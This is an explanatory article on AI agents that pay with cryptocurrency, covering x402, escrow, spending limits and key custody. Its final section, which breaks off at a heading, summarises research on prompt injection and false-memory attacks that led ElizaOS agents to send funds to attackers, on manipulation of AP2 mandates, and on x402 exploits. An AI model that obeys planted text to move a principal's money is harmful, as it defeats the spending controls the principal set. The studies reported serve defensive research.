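# AI agents with money: cryptocurrency payments, task markets and agents that hire humans

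## What does it mean for an AI agent to have money?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as calling an online service, towards a goal that somebody gave it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Developers have recently begun to connect agents to cryptocurrency so that the agents can buy data or computing time, pay other agents, and offer people money for jobs that software cannot do.

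In an invented example, a soft-drinks company wants to know whether a shop still keeps the company's fridge by the door, and an employee asks an agent to find out. The agent buys the shop's address and opening hours from an online directory for a fraction of a cent. No directory records where the fridge is now, so the agent offers five dollars to anyone who will photograph it. Someone sends a photo, the agent checks it against the request and accepts it, and the photographer receives the five dollars.

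The first purchase takes place between two programs. The directory offers an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can use to request something from another without a web page. The agent may reach the API through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since revised with data to September 2026) describes MCP as a standard for giving an agent access to tools and data. The language model only produces text, and other software turns a line of that text into a request or a payment.

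The money is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers that shows how much each address holds. To move money out of an address, someone must sign the transfer with that address's private key, a long secret number. Software uses the key to compute a signature that the other computers can check without learning the key. A wallet is whatever lets its holder sign payments, either the private key itself or a service that guards it. When people say that an agent "has" money, they mean that its software can get a transfer signed.

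Agents mostly pay in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value. The usual one is USDC, whose fixed value is one US dollar. The blockchain network also charges a fee, known as gas, to process each transaction. A high fee can make tiny purchases impractical, as when sending half a cent costs thirty cents. Visa's article *Agentic Payments* (2026), on research the company commissioned and funded, concedes that fixed card fees rule out payments this small and says newer blockchains have cut settlement costs to fractions of a cent.

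The same article says the average payment is a fraction of a cent on both of the protocols it covers, but its own totals give much higher averages. It reports about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions for x402, an open protocol in which a server states a price and the agent's software responds with a signed stablecoin transfer. That is nearly 14 cents per transaction. The average for the newer protocol is about 22 cents. The typical payment may still be far smaller if a few large ones raise the average. But the half-cent purchase in the example is best read as something agents can now do, not as the measured average.

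Paying the photographer is harder, because work and money cannot change hands at the same instant. The photographer may never go to the shop if the agent pays first, and she may never be paid if she goes first. The old remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer accepts the work. A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain that controls funds by fixed rules, can hold the money instead. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of a client who hires a developer to build a website for $500. The client puts the money into the contract, which locks it and releases it when the developer reports that the site is finished and the client agrees. The developer can also give up the job by sending a message. If the developer claims to have finished and the client disagrees, a judge named in the contract decides after seven days.

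The program can hold the money and count the days, but it cannot judge whether a website is any good or a photograph shows the right fridge. Buterin left that to the client and the judge. In the soft-drinks case, a language model takes the client's role.

### Controlling a key and owning the money

The computers that keep the ledger check whether the signature matches the address, but they cannot tell whether it came from the agent, the employee who set the agent up, the wallet service, or a thief who copied the key. Several parties can therefore control the same money at once, and any of them could empty the address. Control of the key does not establish which of them owns the money.

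*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) makes the same distinction: software carries out the action, while the legal principal remains a human or an institution. On that account, the five dollars belonged to the company until the photographer received them, and "the agent's money" is shorthand for money the agent could spend. Private keys don't settle the separate dispute over whether the law should ever treat an agent as a person that can own things.

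### Paying a service, hiring an agent, hiring a person

When an agent pays for a service such as the directory, the seller has already set the product and the price, and the reply comes back almost at once. If the data are useless, the principal has lost very little. Visa calls small payments between pieces of software "micro commerce". It contrasts them with "macro commerce", in which an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for somebody at ordinary consumer prices, and existing card networks work well enough.

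Now suppose the company has ten thousand photographs to check, and its agent hires a second agent, run by another firm, to check them. The product does not exist at the time of the deal, so somebody must describe the job, choose among candidates and judge the result. The second agent may in turn depend on somebody else's model, a data provider, a wallet operator or yet another agent. Gong observes that the familiar problem of supervising a delegate then extends along the whole chain. Every step with economic consequences has to stay within what the company permitted, so it is no longer enough to know that the company authorised its own agent.

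An agent that hires a human runs into all of this, and the worker has something at stake too. The photographer spends an hour of her day, the shopkeeper may object to her, and she may not know who wants the picture or why. Such jobs are often posted as bounties, which are tasks with a stated reward for whoever completes them. RentAHuman is one site that invites agents to post them. If a bounty arrives through an API or MCP, a program placed it, but a language model didn't necessarily decide to, since a person can write a ten-line script that posts the same job every morning.

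Gong would count that script as part of agent-to-agent finance if it has authority over a wallet, because he draws the boundary at the power to start or shape a transaction under delegated authority. A clever chatbot that cannot create an obligation falls outside. This boundary is sensible for assessing financial risk, since a stupid script can lose as much money as a clever one, but it is poor for measuring how often an AI chose to buy something. Anyone who counts "agents" therefore has to say whether they mean software with the power to transact or AI that chooses what to buy.

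### How much the agent decides

In the most cautious arrangement, a human approves each payment. The agent finds the directory, fills in the order and waits for the employee to confirm before any money moves. This gives her a chance to catch mistakes, but it makes half-cent purchases pointless because her time costs far more than the data.

In a second arrangement, a human sets a budget and the agent spends within it. Most of the payment tools that Shen and colleagues describe suit this arrangement. One is the mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement of what a principal allows an agent to buy. Another is the use of newer kinds of blockchain account that give an agent limited authority, which the owner can revoke, whereas a private key alone would give the agent full control of the wallet. The employee might allow the agent to spend twenty dollars a day, on data and photographs only,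 until Friday. She would no longer see each purchase, but she would have limited how much she could lose.

In the third arrangement, no human is involved. Calling such an agent "autonomous" often means only that nobody approves or limits its payments, although somebody could switch it off. Under Buterin's much stricter 2014 definition, nobody even needs to know that an autonomous agent exists. He gave a computer virus as an existing example and, as a hypothetical one, a cloud-computing business that starts on one rented server, earns money, and rents more servers on which it installs copies of itself. He thought such agents were among the hardest things to build because their environment is hostile as well as complicated. For example, a dishonest hosting company could find all the copies and replace them with ones that cheat.

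Buterin also saw that people can still control a system that makes its own decisions. Whoever supplies all the information behind a decision in effect makes it. He imagined an automated company's data providers colluding to feed it false information, so that it would send away all its money as if to buy computing power. People can also step in when something breaks. In 2013 the Bitcoin ledger split in two because two versions of its software treated different entries as valid. The operators of the large mining pools, the groups of computers that add new entries, met in a chat room and agreed which branch to support. Six hours later that branch had overtaken the other. Buterin still classed Bitcoin as autonomous, though imperfectly so.

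For evidence of which arrangement is common, Gong cites a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the AI uses the firms reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, and only a small share were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old and covers AI in general, not agents with wallets, so it is weak evidence about the soft-drinks company. It does suggest that regulated firms were handing over decisions piecemeal.

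### Where the idea came from

Researchers worked out much of this long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a network of computers can share out work without a central controller. A computer with a task acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement giving the task, who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may split the task and become a manager itself. In Smith's example, a map of road traffic, the manager needs sensors in a certain area. Each bid lists a computer's position and sensors, and the award names the sensors to use.

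No computer pays another in that example. The bids describe ability, and the computers all work toward the same goal, so a manager has no reason to guard against deliberately false bids. A later system for sharing out deliveries between transport centres added prices. Each announcement gave the most a centre would pay, and each bid gave the least another centre would accept.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a meeting and market place, in which pieces of software belonging to different owners charge one another for storage, processor time and services. Each piece passes its costs on to whatever it serves and may add a royalty, so the human user at the end of the chain pays for everything. They noted that below a certain payment size, even the simplest bookkeeping costs more than the deal is worth. They also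 knew of no secure way for machines that distrust each other to make payments, except through a third machine that both trust and that acts as a bank. A blockchain is one answer to that problem, though parties using a stablecoin still have to trust the issuer's promise to redeem it.

Near the end of their paper, Miller and Drexler wrote that once software is competent to judge success, it can hire humans, for instance to solve a problem that needs human knowledge or insight. They also imagined software that notices a need for more hardware, leases room for it and buys it as an investment. The simple programs they had in mind could not judge success. Language models can at least try, and how well they do it matters a good deal to anyone waiting to be paid.

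The web has had a way to request payment since the 1990s, but it went almost unused. HTTP is the protocol by which browsers and servers exchange pages, and in March 1994 somebody asked on a developers' mailing list whether it could support fees for documents. Raggett (1994), in a reply headed *Re: http hooks for payment for services?*, said it could. The server would send error code 402, "Payment Required", with a list of the charging schemes it accepts, and the client would try again with a header called ChargeTo. He added that the scheme still needed a suitable way to authorise the charge. Visa dates the code to 1997, as does Tews (2026), in *402 "Payment Required"*. Fielding, Gettys and colleagues (1997) published version 1.1 of the standard that year, in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, but Raggett's message is almost three years older.

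No agreed way of using the code followed. Mozilla's *402 Payment Required*, a reference page for web developers, still lists it as nonstandard and notes that some payment services send it whenever a payment fails. *Payment Auth Scheme*, a September 2026 proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, sets out how a server should use 402 to demand payment and check it. The proposal is a draft, so the code has gone more than thirty years without a standard. Visa says fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and the web relied on advertising instead.

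In 2014, Buterin made hiring central to the idea. He described an organisation that exists on the internet, owns property, and relies heavily on paying people for tasks that its software cannot do. He summarised this as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", the reverse of an ordinary firm that uses robots. He imagined a set of rules in code at the centre, but reported that others would use the name only for something with more intelligence of its own.

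### Buyers and employers, or tools

People who expect agents to become ordinary buyers and employers treat Buterin's picture as a forecast. Visa writes that a new kind of commerce opens up once an agent can hold a budget and complete a payment, and Tews argues that code 402's time has come because agents need to transact on their own, in real time and at scale. Visa has an obvious interest in more payments, but the argument does not depend on it. Software can make thousands of small purchases an hour that no person would bother with, and if it can also judge work, it can commission it.

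Gong, by contrast, traces an agent's demand back to a person or an institution that wanted something and supplied the money. This holds even when the software starts the purchase, as it may when a research agent needs another dataset or a treasury agent needs cash. On this view, an agent with a wallet is a new way for its owner to spend. Gong still thinks this is important. He expects the economic gain to come from widening the range of actions that people can safely delegate, which he calls bounded autonomy, rather than from giving agents as much freedom as possible.

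The two expectations can both be true of the soft-drinks company's agent, which bought data and hired a photographer with somebody else's money and for somebody else's purpose. They differ on questions that can't be answered from a single purchase. The first is whether agents mostly pay independent sellers or accounts that belong to the same people who run the agents. The second is whether any agent earns enough to cover its own costs, since such an agent can go on buying after its owner stops paying. The third is whether a model chose to post a job for human workers or a person did so through a script. Counting registered agents won't settle these questions, because Shen and colleagues, measuring up to 1 September 2026, found that the technical standards for agents' identities and payments had spread widely while the economic activity passing through them remained limited.

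## How does an AI agent pay for something?

In the soft-drinks example, the company's agent bought a shop's address and opening hours from an online directory. Suppose the record costs $0.006 and the directory takes payment through x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls x402 the most widely deployed protocol for agent payments. It is also the simplest place to start, because several other designs deal with problems that x402 doesn't handle.

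### One purchase, step by step

The agent's software sends the directory an ordinary web request for the record, without payment. The directory's server returns code 402 and a list of ways to pay. Under the x402 specification, each entry gives a network, a token, an amount, the address to pay and a time limit. Amounts are in the token's smallest unit, which for USDC is a millionth of a dollar, so the price of $0.006 appears as 6000.

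The agent's software chooses an entry and prepares an authorisation, a message that permits one particular transfer. Kim, Britz and Knott proposed the format in *ERC-3009* (2020), which x402's developers call by its older label, EIP-3009. The authorisation contains the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, a start time, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that stops anyone from using the same authorisation twice. In the specification's sample, the expiry is 65 seconds after the start. The wallet signs all six values and the identity of the token and the network. The software then resends its original request with the signed message attached.

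No money has moved yet. The authorisation works like a cheque made out to the directory, and anyone who holds it can submit it to the blockchain.

The server could check the signed authorisation and submit it for payment itself, but the developers recommend leaving both jobs to a facilitator, an intermediary described in x402's *Facilitator*. The facilitator confirms that the signature is genuine, the payer has enough USDC, the amount covers the price, the authorisation is within its time limits and its details match the directory's terms. It then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.

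If the payment passes, the server looks up the record but holds it until the payment settles, according to Coinbase's *How x402 Works*. To settle the payment, the facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the gas and waits for confirmation that 6000 units of USDC have moved from the company's address to the directory's. The server then sends the record with a receipt that identifies the transaction. If settlement fails, the agent gets another 402 response and no record.

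### What each party can and cannot do

The directory never receives the company's private key. It cannot take more than 6000 units, because changing any field would make the signature invalid. For the same reason, the facilitator cannot divert the money, which it never holds. It can still refuse a payment or submit it too late. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, a hosted service, declines payments involving addresses that are under US sanctions or that it classifies as high-risk. If a facilitator declines a payment, the directory could try another or submit the payment itself.

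A seller's main risk is doing work without being paid, because verification only shows that the transfer would have succeeded when it was checked. An agent with exactly $0.006 in its wallet could sign authorisations for two sellers, and both would pass the check although only one could settle. The other seller would have done its lookup for nothing. That loss is trivial for a database record but would matter for an expensive computation.

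Solana, another large blockchain, reports success even when someone submits the same payment again. A dishonest buyer could therefore get several resources for the price of one by quickly resubmitting a payment. The standard x402 software now keeps a record of each payment for 120 seconds and rejects duplicates, but a seller who settles without a facilitator has to build their own check.

The buyer takes a different risk, because the directory could take the money and send opening hours that are ten years out of date. x402 has no step for checking the answer. A fixed-price x402 payment is irreversible once it goes through, so the company gets its money back only if the directory chooses to return it. Kim and colleagues included a way to cancel an authorisation, but it is optional for whoever creates the token and works only before the transfer. A company that loses $0.006 this way can easily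 accept the loss and find another directory, but the same rules would be alarming for a $600 purchase.

### What the blockchain does not record

After the purchase, the ledger shows that one address paid 6000 units of USDC to another by signed authorisation, and that a third address, the facilitator's, submitted the transaction. The ledger does not contain the request, the 402 reply or the record itself, so nobody can tell from it what the agent bought or whether it arrived.

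The ledger doesn't show that this was an x402 payment. Ling and colleagues point out that only the web exchange makes it one, and that exchange takes place off the blockchain. Other businesses use the same kind of authorisation for their own purposes. In *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), the blockchain data company Bitquery traced most of that $2.6 billion to a service that moves USDC between blockchains.

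The ledger also doesn't record who controls an address, so patterns of funding are hard to interpret. When one source funds hundreds of wallets, somebody may be paying himself through many accounts, but companies that manage wallets for their customers' agents also fund them this way. Anyone who wants to know how much agents buy has to infer it from indirect signs like these.

### What it costs to move $0.006

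The price in the example is the median payment that Bitquery found on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, in August 2026. Gas came to about a fifth of that, or roughly 0.12 cents. If a card processor charged a fixed 30 cents per transaction, that fee would be fifty times the price of the record, even without the percentage it would add. The record would have to cost $1.50 for the fixed fee to be a fifth of its price.

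A fifth is still a large fee, but the share falls as payments get larger because gas does not depend on the amount. The same 0.12 cents is 12 percent of a one-cent payment and about 1 percent of a ten-cent payment. Gas also varies over time. Ling and colleagues estimated that facilitators on Base paid $355,583 in gas for 136.7 million payments between September 2025 and June 2026, or about 0.26 cents each. That would be over 40 percent of a $0.006 payment.

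The facilitator pays the gas, so it has to recover the cost or run at a loss. Coinbase gives each seller 1,000 free transactions a month, then charges 0.1 cents for each additional one, which is 17 percent of $0.006. By Bitquery's estimate, that fee would not quite cover the gas for a payment submitted on its own. Bitquery reported that only one processor charges for its services, but it was looking at fees written into the payments, where Coinbase's charge to sellers would not appear.

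The $0.006 median mostly reflects one buyer, so it doesn't show what agents in general pay. One wallet on Base sent 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each to a single address over 52 days. If it sent them at an even rate, it made around four fifths of all the payments Bitquery counted on Base in August.

The mean is even less representative. The median is the middle payment when all payments are sorted by size, while the mean is the total amount divided by the number of payments. If an agent makes 99 payments of $0.006 and one of $13, the median is $0.006 and the mean is nearly 14 cents. Visa's totals for x402 give the same mean, so Visa's "fraction of a cent" can be true only of the median.

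The mean also depends heavily on which payments are counted. Ling and colleagues' figures for payments submitted by known x402 facilitators on Base give a mean of 32 cents. Adding all other USDC payments of the same type increases the count by less than 3 percent but raises the mean to $5.50. Bitquery's totals for Base in August, which do not depend on a list of facilitators, give a mean of $3.70.

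### Paying in batches

An agent that buys repeatedly from the same directory can use batch settlement to avoid a blockchain transaction for every record. The x402 developers announced the scheme on 11 May 2026, according to x402's *Writing*, their list of announcements. As x402's *Batch Settlement* explains, the buyer first deposits USDC in a smart contract. With each request, it signs a voucher for the running total it owes: $0.006 after the first record, $0.012 after the second, $0.018 after the third. The directory can check a voucher immediately and needs to keep only each buyer's latest one. From time to time, it submits the latest vouchers from many buyers in one transaction, and another transaction pays out the money.

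The deposit shows the directory that the money exists, and the directory cannot claim more than the latest voucher allows. It has to claim in time, because the buyer can withdraw any unclaimed money after a delay (one day in the developers' sample settings).

The savings depend on the size of the deposit. By default the software deposits five times the price of a request, so a buyer of cheap records has to top up often. The following table assumes that every blockchain transaction costs 0.12 cents in gas and that no other buyer shares the cost of claiming. Both assumptions are crude, since a transaction that handles vouchers probably costs more than a plain transfer, but many buyers would normally share the cost of claiming.

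| How the agent pays for 100 records at $0.006 | Payments or transactions | Fees | Fees as a share of the $0.60 spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate x402 payments | 100 | 12 cents | 20% |
| Batched, with a deposit for every five records | 22 | 2.6 cents | 4.4% |
| Batched, with one deposit for all the records | 3 | 0.4 cents | 0.6% |
| Separate card payments with a fixed 30-cent fee | 100 | $30 | 5,000% |
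| One card payment for all the records | 1 | 30 cents | 50% |

Circle, which issues USDC, offers its own batching. It estimates that the smallest practical payment is about one cent when each payment settles separately and a ten-thousandth of a cent when payments are batched. By that standard, the median payment on Base is too small to settle separately. But Bitquery found that the largest facilitator on Base was still submitting one payment per transaction in August, three months after the x402 scheme came out.

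Sellers have also been slow to adopt the "upto" scheme, in which a buyer authorises a maximum and pays only for what it uses. Coinbase gives the example of charging by computing time. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's catalogue of more than 25,000 resources in June 2026 and found 259 that offered the scheme. A single address that had never received a payment on Base accounted for 185 of them.

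### Designs for other problems

An x402 signature proves that somebody with the key permitted the transfer, but not that the employee wanted the record. Half a cent isn't worth disputing, but a company might refuse to accept a $900 fridge that its agent ordered. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem with signed mandates. The company might sign a mandate allowing the agent to buy one fridge for at most $900 before Friday. The seller can check the order against the mandate and keep the mandate as evidence. A mandate doesn't move money, so the parties still need a card, stablecoin or other means of payment.

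OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is for checkout in a conversation. It gives a chatbot and a shop a common way to exchange the order and payment details, so someone who asks the chatbot for running shoes can buy a pair without leaving the chat. The buyer is there to approve the order, and shoes cost enough that a card fee doesn't matter. When an agent buys directory records at four in the morning, nobody is there to approve the order, and the records cost so little that a card fee does matter.

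Stripe and Tempo built the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which launched in March 2026 and, like x402, lets one program charge another. Visa, which contributed to MPP, describes it as a two-party design, whereas x402 usually also relies on a facilitator. MPP can settle in ordinary currency or on a blockchain, which would suit a seller who wants to charge software without choosing between cards and stablecoins.

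The card networks start from systems they already run. Visa says that Visa Intelligent Commerce, like AP2 and the Trusted Agent Protocol, extends the card industry's existing methods for authorising purchases and managing fraud to purchases that an agent starts. In an announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026), a Mastercard executive linked the company's product, Agent Pay for Machines, to adoption by businesses and to machine payments at scale.

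That announcement concerned x402, which shows how far the camps overlap. Coinbase and Cloudflare developed the protocol, and in April Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) reported that they and Stripe were forming a nonprofit foundation to govern it. Bloomberg described x402 as one of at least two competing standards. The foundation began work on 14 July under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, and took over the protocol from Coinbase. Its 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Stripe. Microsoft expressed support in April but is not on the July membership list.

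Membership in the foundation is weak evidence that a company will use x402. Stripe, for example, is a member but also built MPP. Companies may join to have a say in whichever standard wins. The protocol's neutral governance doesn't cover the services around it, and Coinbase still sells a facilitator and runs the main catalogue where agents look for sellers. The x402 specification now lets a server ask for an ordinary currency instead of a token, but USDC is still the usual choice.

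### Who holds the key

All of the stablecoin payments above depend on a signature, so the company has to decide where to keep the key that produces it.

The simplest arrangement is to store the key on the computer where the agent runs. The agent's software can then sign payments without waiting for approval, but anyone who copies the key can empty the wallet. The company can limit the damage by keeping only a few dollars in the wallet.

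A company can also leave its agent's key with a custody service such as Fireblocks. *x402 getting started* describes Fireblocks software that detects a 402 reply, has the service sign the payment and then repeats the request. The software can run as an MCP server, so a language model uses it like any other tool and never needs the key. The service can also refuse to sign. But the company has to trust the service to stay online, guard the key and apply the right rules.

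A third option is a smart account, a program on the blockchain that holds money and decides which signatures to accept. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key with narrower powers and an expiry date. Kim and colleagues did not design their authorisation for smart accounts, so Nevermined, a company that sells payment tools for agents, proposes settling these payments through other smart contracts in its *x402 Smart Accounts Extension*. Those contracts can also handle subscriptions and prepaid credits.

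### How spending limits work

The x402 specification leaves budgets to the buyer's own software. The facilitator checks whether the company can afford a payment, but not whether the company wanted to make it. PolicyLayer's *What is x402 Payment Verification?* draws the same distinction. PolicyLayer sells the missing check, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but the specification supports the claim.

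The check has to happen before the wallet signs. Suppose the employee sets these rules for the directory purchases:

- The agent may pay up to 5 cents for one record and up to $20 a day in total.
- It may pay only sellers on a list that she has approved.
- Its permission ends on Friday.
- Any payment above 5 cents waits for her approval.

When the agent proposes a payment, a separate program checks it against the rules, then has the wallet sign it, refuses it, or messages the employee. The program has to be separate because a language model can misread or ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions, and people can try to persuade the model to break that limit.

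The program should count a payment against the daily cap as soon as the wallet signs it, since the seller can still cash a signed authorisation until it expires. Kim and colleagues chose random nonces so that one wallet could have many authorisations outstanding at once. If the program counted payments only after they settled, the agent could go far over the cap in the meantime.

A cap on total spending does not ensure sensible purchases either. At $0.006 per record, the agent could spend $20 buying the same useless record more than 3,300 times. A limit on the number of payments per hour would catch that sooner.

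The list of approved sellers has a different weakness, which is that it can block honest sellers. Under x402, the server gives the payment address in its 402 reply, and the current version allows that address to change from one request to the next. A seller's new address may not be on a list of blockchain addresses, so it can be easier to approve web domains. Either kind of list also stops the agent from buying from sellers that nobody at the company has heard of, and finding and using such sellers is one of the main things people hope agents will do.

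If the employee sets her approval threshold at half a cent, she will get so many requests that she will probably stop reading them, but at $50 she will never see most of what the agent buys. The right level depends on how much the company can afford to lose between checks of its accounts.

Unlike the other controls, a smart account's expiring key is enforced by the blockchain itself. The blockchain rejects the session key after Friday, even if the company's server has crashed or a thief has copied the key. With batch settlement, the buyer can similarly give the agent a separate key that signs only vouchers, which can commit only money already in the deposit. The x402 developers recommend the separate key for speed, but it should also limit the loss if somebody steals it.

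### Cryptocurrency or a budget?

Prepaid credit can cost less than cryptocurrency for tiny purchases. The company could pay the directory $20 by card and draw on the credit for months. A 30-cent card fee would then be 1.5 percent of the money, far below the 20 percent that goes to gas when each payment is made separately. The most familiar argument for cryptocurrency is that it can move tiny sums, and it is cheaper than paying by card for every record, but that is rarely the alternative. Batch settlement is also a form of prepaid credit, with the balance held by a smart contract instead of the directory.

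Prepaid credit works badly when an agent buys once from each of a hundred sellers, because the company would have to open a hundred accounts and leave money in all of them. x402 works better here because the buyer can pay a new seller within seconds, without opening an account.

People also point out that software cannot open a bank account. Gong explains that an agent in conventional finance would have to pass identity checks and a review of who is liable for it, but a program can control a blockchain address without either. He adds that this makes blockchains easier to experiment on but not safer. This matters less to the soft-drinks company, which already has a bank account and could give its agent a card with a limit. The company also has to buy the USDC from somebody first. Having no bank account matters much more to an agent with no company behind it, or to a seller in a country where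 card processors do not operate.

Crypto payments are also programmable. Besides holding money in escrow, a smart contract can divide a payment among several parties or return an unused deposit. According to Bitquery, an escrow system for merchants on Base took in about 168,500 payments in August and refunded 70 of them. Bitquery reads the low number as a sign that buyers were keeping what they bought, but it could also mean that refunds were hard to get. Cards have long allowed a merchant to reserve money and collect it later, and they give buyers a way to dispute a charge, which a plain x402 payment lacks. But Visa admits that the card industry wrote its dispute rules for people, and that nobody has a settled way to reverse a payment after it has passed through a chain of agents.

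The opposing view is that an agent needs permission to spend from a budget and has no use for money of its own. Gong's case for bounded autonomy comes close to this view. The employee wants the agent to spend no more than $20 a day on records and photographs, and has no reason to care whether it pays in USDC.

This seems right for any agent that works for a company or a person, but it doesn't settle which payment system to use, because a budget can limit spending from a stablecoin wallet as easily as from a card. For payments above a few dollars, a card with a limit is usually the better choice, since the fixed card fee matters less and the right to dispute a charge is worth having. Visa, which profits from cards, still concludes that stablecoins suit small payments between programs.

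The case for stablecoins is therefore strongest when an agent makes small purchases from many sellers it has never dealt with. But most of the payments Bitquery counted on Base came from one wallet that paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. Prepaid credit could have handled those purchases.

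## What goes wrong when an agent controls a wallet?

Suppose the soft-drinks company's agent sends the photographer's five dollars to the wrong address. The transfer is final, and the company may not know who controls that address. Card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the cardholder can still dispute a charge after that.

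An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. The busiest wallet on Base makes three payments a second. At that rate, an agent stuck in a loop of five-cent purchases would use up a $20 daily allowance in just over two minutes.

Each of those payments would carry a valid signature, whether the agent was following a stranger's instructions, had misread its balance or was buying something useless. Gong contrasts this with older uses of AI in finance, such as trading signals, which can be wrong without moving any assets. A payment instruction transfers ownership immediately.

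### Text that the agent should not have obeyed

A language model receives its owner's instructions as text, just as it receives web pages, messages and search results. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, to get the agent to treat it as an instruction. If the agent has a wallet, the attacker can use the planted text to try to make it send money.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study led from Princeton University, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an account on X, and set it to post and answer replies. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to an address that the writer said was another of their own accounts. The agent made the transfer, first on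 a test network, where the currency is worthless, and then on the main network with real money.

ElizaOS hides private keys from the model, but that made no difference because the model could still use the wallet software to sign a transfer.

A simple defence stopped this first attack. The researchers had the software label all text from X as data and told the model not to obey anything inside the labels. But the defence failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The agent's memory contained a record of that transfer, and the attacker's request looked similar.

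The researchers then attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS stores its conversations in one database and draws on them for every user and platform, so a message from one user can affect what the agent does for another who never saw it. On the chat service Discord, the researchers hid a false record of earlier exchanges inside an ordinary message. The agent answered the harmless part and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent test currency to the researchers' address.

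To find out how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks, such as withdrawing the same amount the user last deposited, and 564 attacks on them. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put the same false instructions either in data the agent fetched or in its memory. Stronger models resisted the fetched instructions better, and these almost never worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Instructions in memory still worked 55.1 percent of the time against the most advanced model.

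Telling the model to ask the user before any payment did not reliably help. Some of the planted memories contained claims that the user had already approved the action and that no confirmation was needed.

The benchmark inserted false memories directly, so the 55.1 percent measures how often an attack succeeds once a false memory is in place, not how often an outsider could plant one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But part of the weakness is in the software around the model, which let one person's messages affect another person's payments.

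Retraining worked much better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on blockchain tasks that included false memories, and the success rate of 121 attacks fell from 85.1 percent to 1.7 percent. All the attacks targeted single-step tasks and were of the kind the model had trained on. Even a 1.7 percent success rate is worrying when a thief can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have about an 82 percent chance of at least one success. They probably aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again.

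### Valid mandates for the wrong purchase

Version 0.2 of Google's AP2 protocol, from April 2026, lets an agent shop after the user has left. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that order, and the seller and the payment companies check that the order fits the limits.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to attack the protocol without forging a signature. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them High in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

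One threat rated High is false information that reaches the agent before it signs. A dishonest seller might misdescribe a product, or a compromised tool might return the wrong price. The agent then signs a valid mandate for an order the user would not have wanted. The danger is greater when the buyer's and seller's agents use the same MCP server, because whoever compromises that server can influence both sides of the deal.

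The rating is a judgement of severity, not a measured success rate. Aviv and colleagues averaged a conventional security score of 8.3 with a score of 6.5 for the features of AI agents that make the attack worse, then multiplied the average by 0.97 because the attack exists only as a demonstration. The result is 7.2, which rates as High because that category starts at 7.0. The 6.5 is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1, and lowering any one by half a point would have made the threat Medium.

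Having the user present at checkout does not remove the problem. *Beyond the Mandate* cites an earlier test in which planted text changed how an AP2-style shopping agent ranked products and made it leak user data. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which attacked the version of AP2 with the user present, attributes the problem to the mandates, because they protect the payment but not the reasoning that leads to it. The user can refuse the fridge that the agent chose, but she doesn't see the cheaper one that planted text pushed down the list.

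### Paying through x402 and getting nothing

Li, Wang and Wang (2026) showed in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* that a buyer can pay through x402 and still be refused the goods. Anyone who holds the buyer's signed authorisation can submit it, and it passes through whatever equipment handles the seller's web traffic. The researchers tested this against a live service on a test network by submitting a buyer's authorisation to the blockchain before the service did. The payment went through, but the service's attempt to settle then failed, and the buyer got another 402 reply instead of the data.

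The signature fixes who receives the money, so the attacker gains nothing directly. The attack is sabotage rather than theft, unless the attacker is the seller. But an agent could pay again if it treats the second 402 reply as a new request for payment.

Most published x402 flaws cost the seller money, including when the seller is an agent. Li and colleagues sent one payment to a test-network service 1,000 times at once, and the service delivered 248 times but settled the payment only once. In another test, a common web server stored a paid response and gave it to all 1,000 visitors who had not paid. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* that the signature covers the amount and the payee but not the item, so a buyer can sometimes pay for one item and collect another at the same price.

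Both teams reported their findings to the companies concerned. Several of the fixes are ordinary web engineering. For example, a record of accepted payments stopped the duplicate deliveries in the test system of Li and colleagues.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports that researchers have studied x402 and AP2 far more than other protocols, and extends the work to MPP and ACP. The small number of published attacks on the newer designs is therefore weak evidence that they are safer.

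### The agent that gave away 52 million tokens

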